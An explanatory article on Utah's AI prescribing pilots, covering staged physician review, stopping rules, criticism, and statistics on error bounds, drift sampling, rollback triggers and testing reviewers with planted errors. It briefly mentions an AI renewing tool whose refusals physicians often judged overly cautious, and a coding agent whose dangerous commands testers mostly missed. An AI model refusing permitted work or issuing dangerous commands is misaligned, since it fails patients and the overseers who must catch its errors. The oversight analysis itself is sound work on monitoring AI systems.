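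An earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026. Its AI renews clinicians' existing prescriptions for up to 90 days. It covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure and depression, and is not allowed to start a treatment or change a dose. The patient photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses.

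| Stage | Nolla (new prescriptions) | Doctronic (renewals) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve each prescription first | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Physicians review each one afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| Physicians review a sample | Weekly | 5–10% each month |

The Doctronic figures come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and Nolla's come from Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Other accounts of Nolla's stages differ. The company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, so it would end near the 600th. According to the state's page, two physicians approve each prescription in the first stage, and monthly audits cover at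 least 10% in the last.

### Escalation, reports and stopping rules

Doctronic's system must pass a case to a physician when the patient's information conflicts, when a database shows a more recent prescription, or when the case looks medically complicated. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and question it, which adds a check from outside the company.

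Each month, Doctronic reports how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed with it, and any complaints. It must also report any harm it learns of. Either the state office or the company can end the agreement at any time. Under Nolla's more specific stopping rule, the company must report a severe injury, a data breach or a critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription.

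A pilot like Nolla's can apply for lighter review only after it reaches at least 95% agreement with physicians and misses no hard stops "across hundreds of cases". That is hard to achieve in a first stage of 100 patients. Doctronic's review plan lists similar measures but sets no thresholds for them.

### The first results

Seven months after its launch, Doctronic's pilot was still in the first stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They wanted more information about the rest, which went to a second physician. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

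The 97% figure is biased upward because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned. This second look could raise the rate, but it could not catch renewals that the first physician should have questioned but didn't. Both physicians also relied on information that the AI had gathered, so if it never asked about a side effect, neither would have known. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent review.

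*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, reports that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is a sensible standard for matters of judgement, but two physicians can agree because they both overlooked the same thing.

### Objections from physicians

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to immediately suspend the Doctronic pilot, which the board had learned of only after its launch. It argued that every renewal is a chance to adjust the dose and look for side effects, and that patients who miss these checks may stay on an unsuitable drug for years. The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician still approved every renewal. This is a good answer for the first stage, but the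 board was also worried about the later stages. The state has since set up a working group with the board.

The American College of Physicians (2026) objected that agreement rates do not by themselves show that a system is safe to use alone. It wants independent evidence on whether the AI misses important problems, and warns that reviewing physicians may trust the AI too much. The state's best reply so far is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, which says that nobody reported a serious incident in the first three months and that Doctronic rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most. That is reassuring, but the ratings are the company's own, and the state says it does not yet have robust evidence of benefits either.

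Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI's questions may improve on ordinary care, even if they fall short of a careful consultation. Agreement rates can't show whether the AI improves on ordinary care, because they compare it with its reviewers and not with ordinary renewals.

Nolla's pilot also raises a legal question. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the system is a medical device that needs federal approval. She says a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones.

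### What a clean record proves

Suppose that an AI makes a serious error in a share p of cases. The chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, 100 cases will be free of errors only 0.6% of the time, so a clean record is strong evidence against an error rate that high. If p is 1%, they will be free of errors 37% of the time, so a clean record is quite compatible with it. Statisticians usually draw the line where a clean record would have had a 5% chance:

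(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the 95% upper bound on the error rate, and 3/n is a good approximation. A similar calculation gives the bound after one or two errors:

| Cases reviewed | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.38% | 0.50% |

After one error in 100 cases, reviewers need about 60 more cases without an error to bring the upper bound on the error rate back to 3%. A company that fixes the fault can fairly leave the error out of the count only if it also leaves out the error-free cases from before the fix.

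Only reviewed cases count toward the bound on the error rate. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will review 10% of cases in its second stage, but the agreement requires a review of all 1,000. If the reviews find no errors, the bound is 0.3% with 1,000 reviews and 3% with 100.

Checking hard stops takes even more cases, because only patients who should trigger one can reveal a miss. Suppose 5% of Nolla's first 500 patients, or 25 people, are pregnant or have another reason for a hard stop. Even if the system catches all 25, its true miss rate for such cases could be as high as 11%.

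Rare harm is the hardest to rule out. Suppose one prescription in 2,000 does serious damage. There is a 78% chance that the first 500 patients would include no such case, but if the company went on to treat 100,000 people, about 50 would be harmed. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without any such harm. If the letters office audited 200 replies a day, it would need 150 working days to check that many.

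No pilot of this size can give that assurance, so most of the protection has to come from limits on what the AI may prescribe. Nolla's system can't order isotretinoin, a powerful acne pill, and neither system can prescribe controlled substances such as opioids. The state says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer does more harm or is harder to undo.

### Why the true error rate may be higher

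The bound assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, the upper bound on the error rate after 100 clean reviews is about 6%, not 3%. If they notice only 13.6%, the share of a coding agent's dangerous commands that testers stopped, the bound is 22%.

The two physicians in Nolla's first stage could help estimate how many errors they miss, provided they work separately. Suppose the first finds eight errors and the second finds six, including four that the first also found. The second physician caught half of the first one's eight, so she probably catches about half of all errors. Since she found six, the total is probably about 12. Together they found ten different errors, which leaves about two that both missed. This estimate is too low if they tend to overlook the same errors.

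People who sign up for a new app in its first weeks may also be younger, healthier or better at describing their symptoms than later patients. Doctronic's original plan spread the first 250 patients over about 190 drugs, so many drugs would have had only one or two cases. Even after five cases without an error, the upper bound on a drug's error rate is 45%. The state later changed the rule so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. This is an improvement, although a group can still contain one unusually risky drug. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

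Repeat customers reduce the evidence further. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If a patient forgets to mention a kidney problem, the same omission can affect all three, so 250 prescriptions may give the state less evidence than one prescription each for 250 patients would.

Finally, the record applies only to the version of the system that produced it. Physicians thought 31% of the Doctronic AI's refusals to renew were overly cautious, and the company's other founder said it could "tune the system" to approve more. The tuned system would approve the kind of case the old one refused, so the old record includes no such approvals. After such a change, physicians should go back to reviewing every case until the new version has its own record.

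### Detecting drift with a weekly sample

Once physicians review only a sample, it has to reveal whether the AI has got worse, since people who use an AI case by case rarely notice. The chance that a sample of n cases contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a weekly sample of 20:

| True error rate | Sample contains an error | Reviewer finds one, if she catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 10% |
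| 5% | 64% | 40% |

If the error rate rises from 1% to 5%, more than a third of the weekly samples will still contain no errors. A single error is also weak evidence of drift, because even at a 1% error rate, one appears about every five or six weeks.

Pooling the samples makes a rise in the error rate easier to detect. Suppose the letters office investigates whenever the last four weekly samples, 80 letters in all, contain three or more errors. If the error rate is still 1%, chance alone will trigger an investigation about 5% of the time. If the rate has risen to 5%, the office has a 77% chance of noticing. But an office that sends 1,000 letters a day would send about 800 extra bad letters in those four weeks. If a clerk read 20 letters a day instead of 20 a week, she would check 80 letters in four days, after about 160 extra bad letters.

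The number of renewals reviewed matters more than the percentage. Doctronic's agreement sets a percentage, and 5% of 200 renewals in a month is only ten. With an error rate of 5%, those ten would contain at least one error about 40% of the time. A minimum number of reviews would work better in months with few renewals.

A random sample also often misses faults that affect few people. If the AI mishandles one drug that makes up 1% of renewals, a weekly sample of 20 will include that drug less than one week in five. Physicians could review some cases chosen at random and others chosen because they involve rare drugs, new drugs or patients with several illnesses. They should use only the random cases to estimate the overall error rate.

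### When full review should resume

Applicants in Utah have to describe a "protocol for phase rollback", according to Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*. It is easier to write such a rule before the pilot starts than after a company has sent its reviewers home. For the letters office, the rule could be that clerks go back to reading every draft when:

- one serious error reaches a citizen, such as a wrong appeal deadline
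- the pooled sample contains three or more errors
- the supplier changes the model, or the office changes its instructions
- the model starts to handle a new kind of letter
- nobody has reviewed the sample for two weeks

Full review can be limited to the affected letters if the cause is clear. After an error about appeal deadlines, for example, the office can still send letters about opening hours without review. The clerks return to sampling once they have a new clean record of the agreed length, not on a fixed date. The office also has to keep enough trained clerks to resume full review. If it has cut staff because the sample looked good, it may have to stop sending letters instead.

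### Testing the reviewers

Utah's published safeguards test the AI more than they test its reviewers, although the whole record depends on what the reviewers notice. Airports have long had a method for measuring what their screeners notice, called threat image projection. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Whether or not the screener flags it, a message then tells her that it was a test. The airport can use the results to calculate what share of planted threats she catches.

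Like factory inspectors, people who search images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback kept people more alert when targets became rare again. This was only a partial remedy, because the practice mostly made people readier to report a target, which also means more false alarms.

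Measuring one clerk's catch rate takes many planted errors. If she catches 40 of 50, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend pooling results over time and using a large, representative collection of threats. The planted errors must also resemble the model's real ones, because a test made of misspelt names would measure only how well she spots misspelt names.

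The coding experiment with the planted dangerous command, published in August 2026, is the closest recent trial with people who review AI output. Each tester got one planted command, so the experiment measured how many testers caught it, but not whether regular tests would keep them alert or how they would feel about being tested regularly. Those effects remain unproven for AI review, as does any loss of time or trust.

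If the office adds ten drafts with planted errors to its 1,000 daily drafts, the clerks spend about 20 extra minutes a day reading them, or 1% of the 33 hours that a full review takes. Somebody also has to write the planted drafts, and the mail system has to block any that a clerk approves. In a few months, the office would have a useful estimate for each of its four clerks.

Clerks may feel spied on when the office tests them with planted errors, so it should tell them about the tests beforehand and not punish individual misses. The tests can also make the model seem less reliable than it is. If its real error rate is 0.1%, clerks would see ten planted errors for every real one. They might come to distrust good drafts and introduce errors by "correcting" them. Telling clerks immediately which errors were planted should help. To check for this problem, the office can compare how many good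 drafts clerks change before and after the tests begin.

Dividing the number of errors found by the catch rate also corrects the audit for missed errors. If physicians find two serious errors in 500 prescriptions and catch 60% of planted ones, the best estimate is 2 / 0.6, or about 3.3 serious errors. This raises the estimated error rate from 0.4% to 0.7%.
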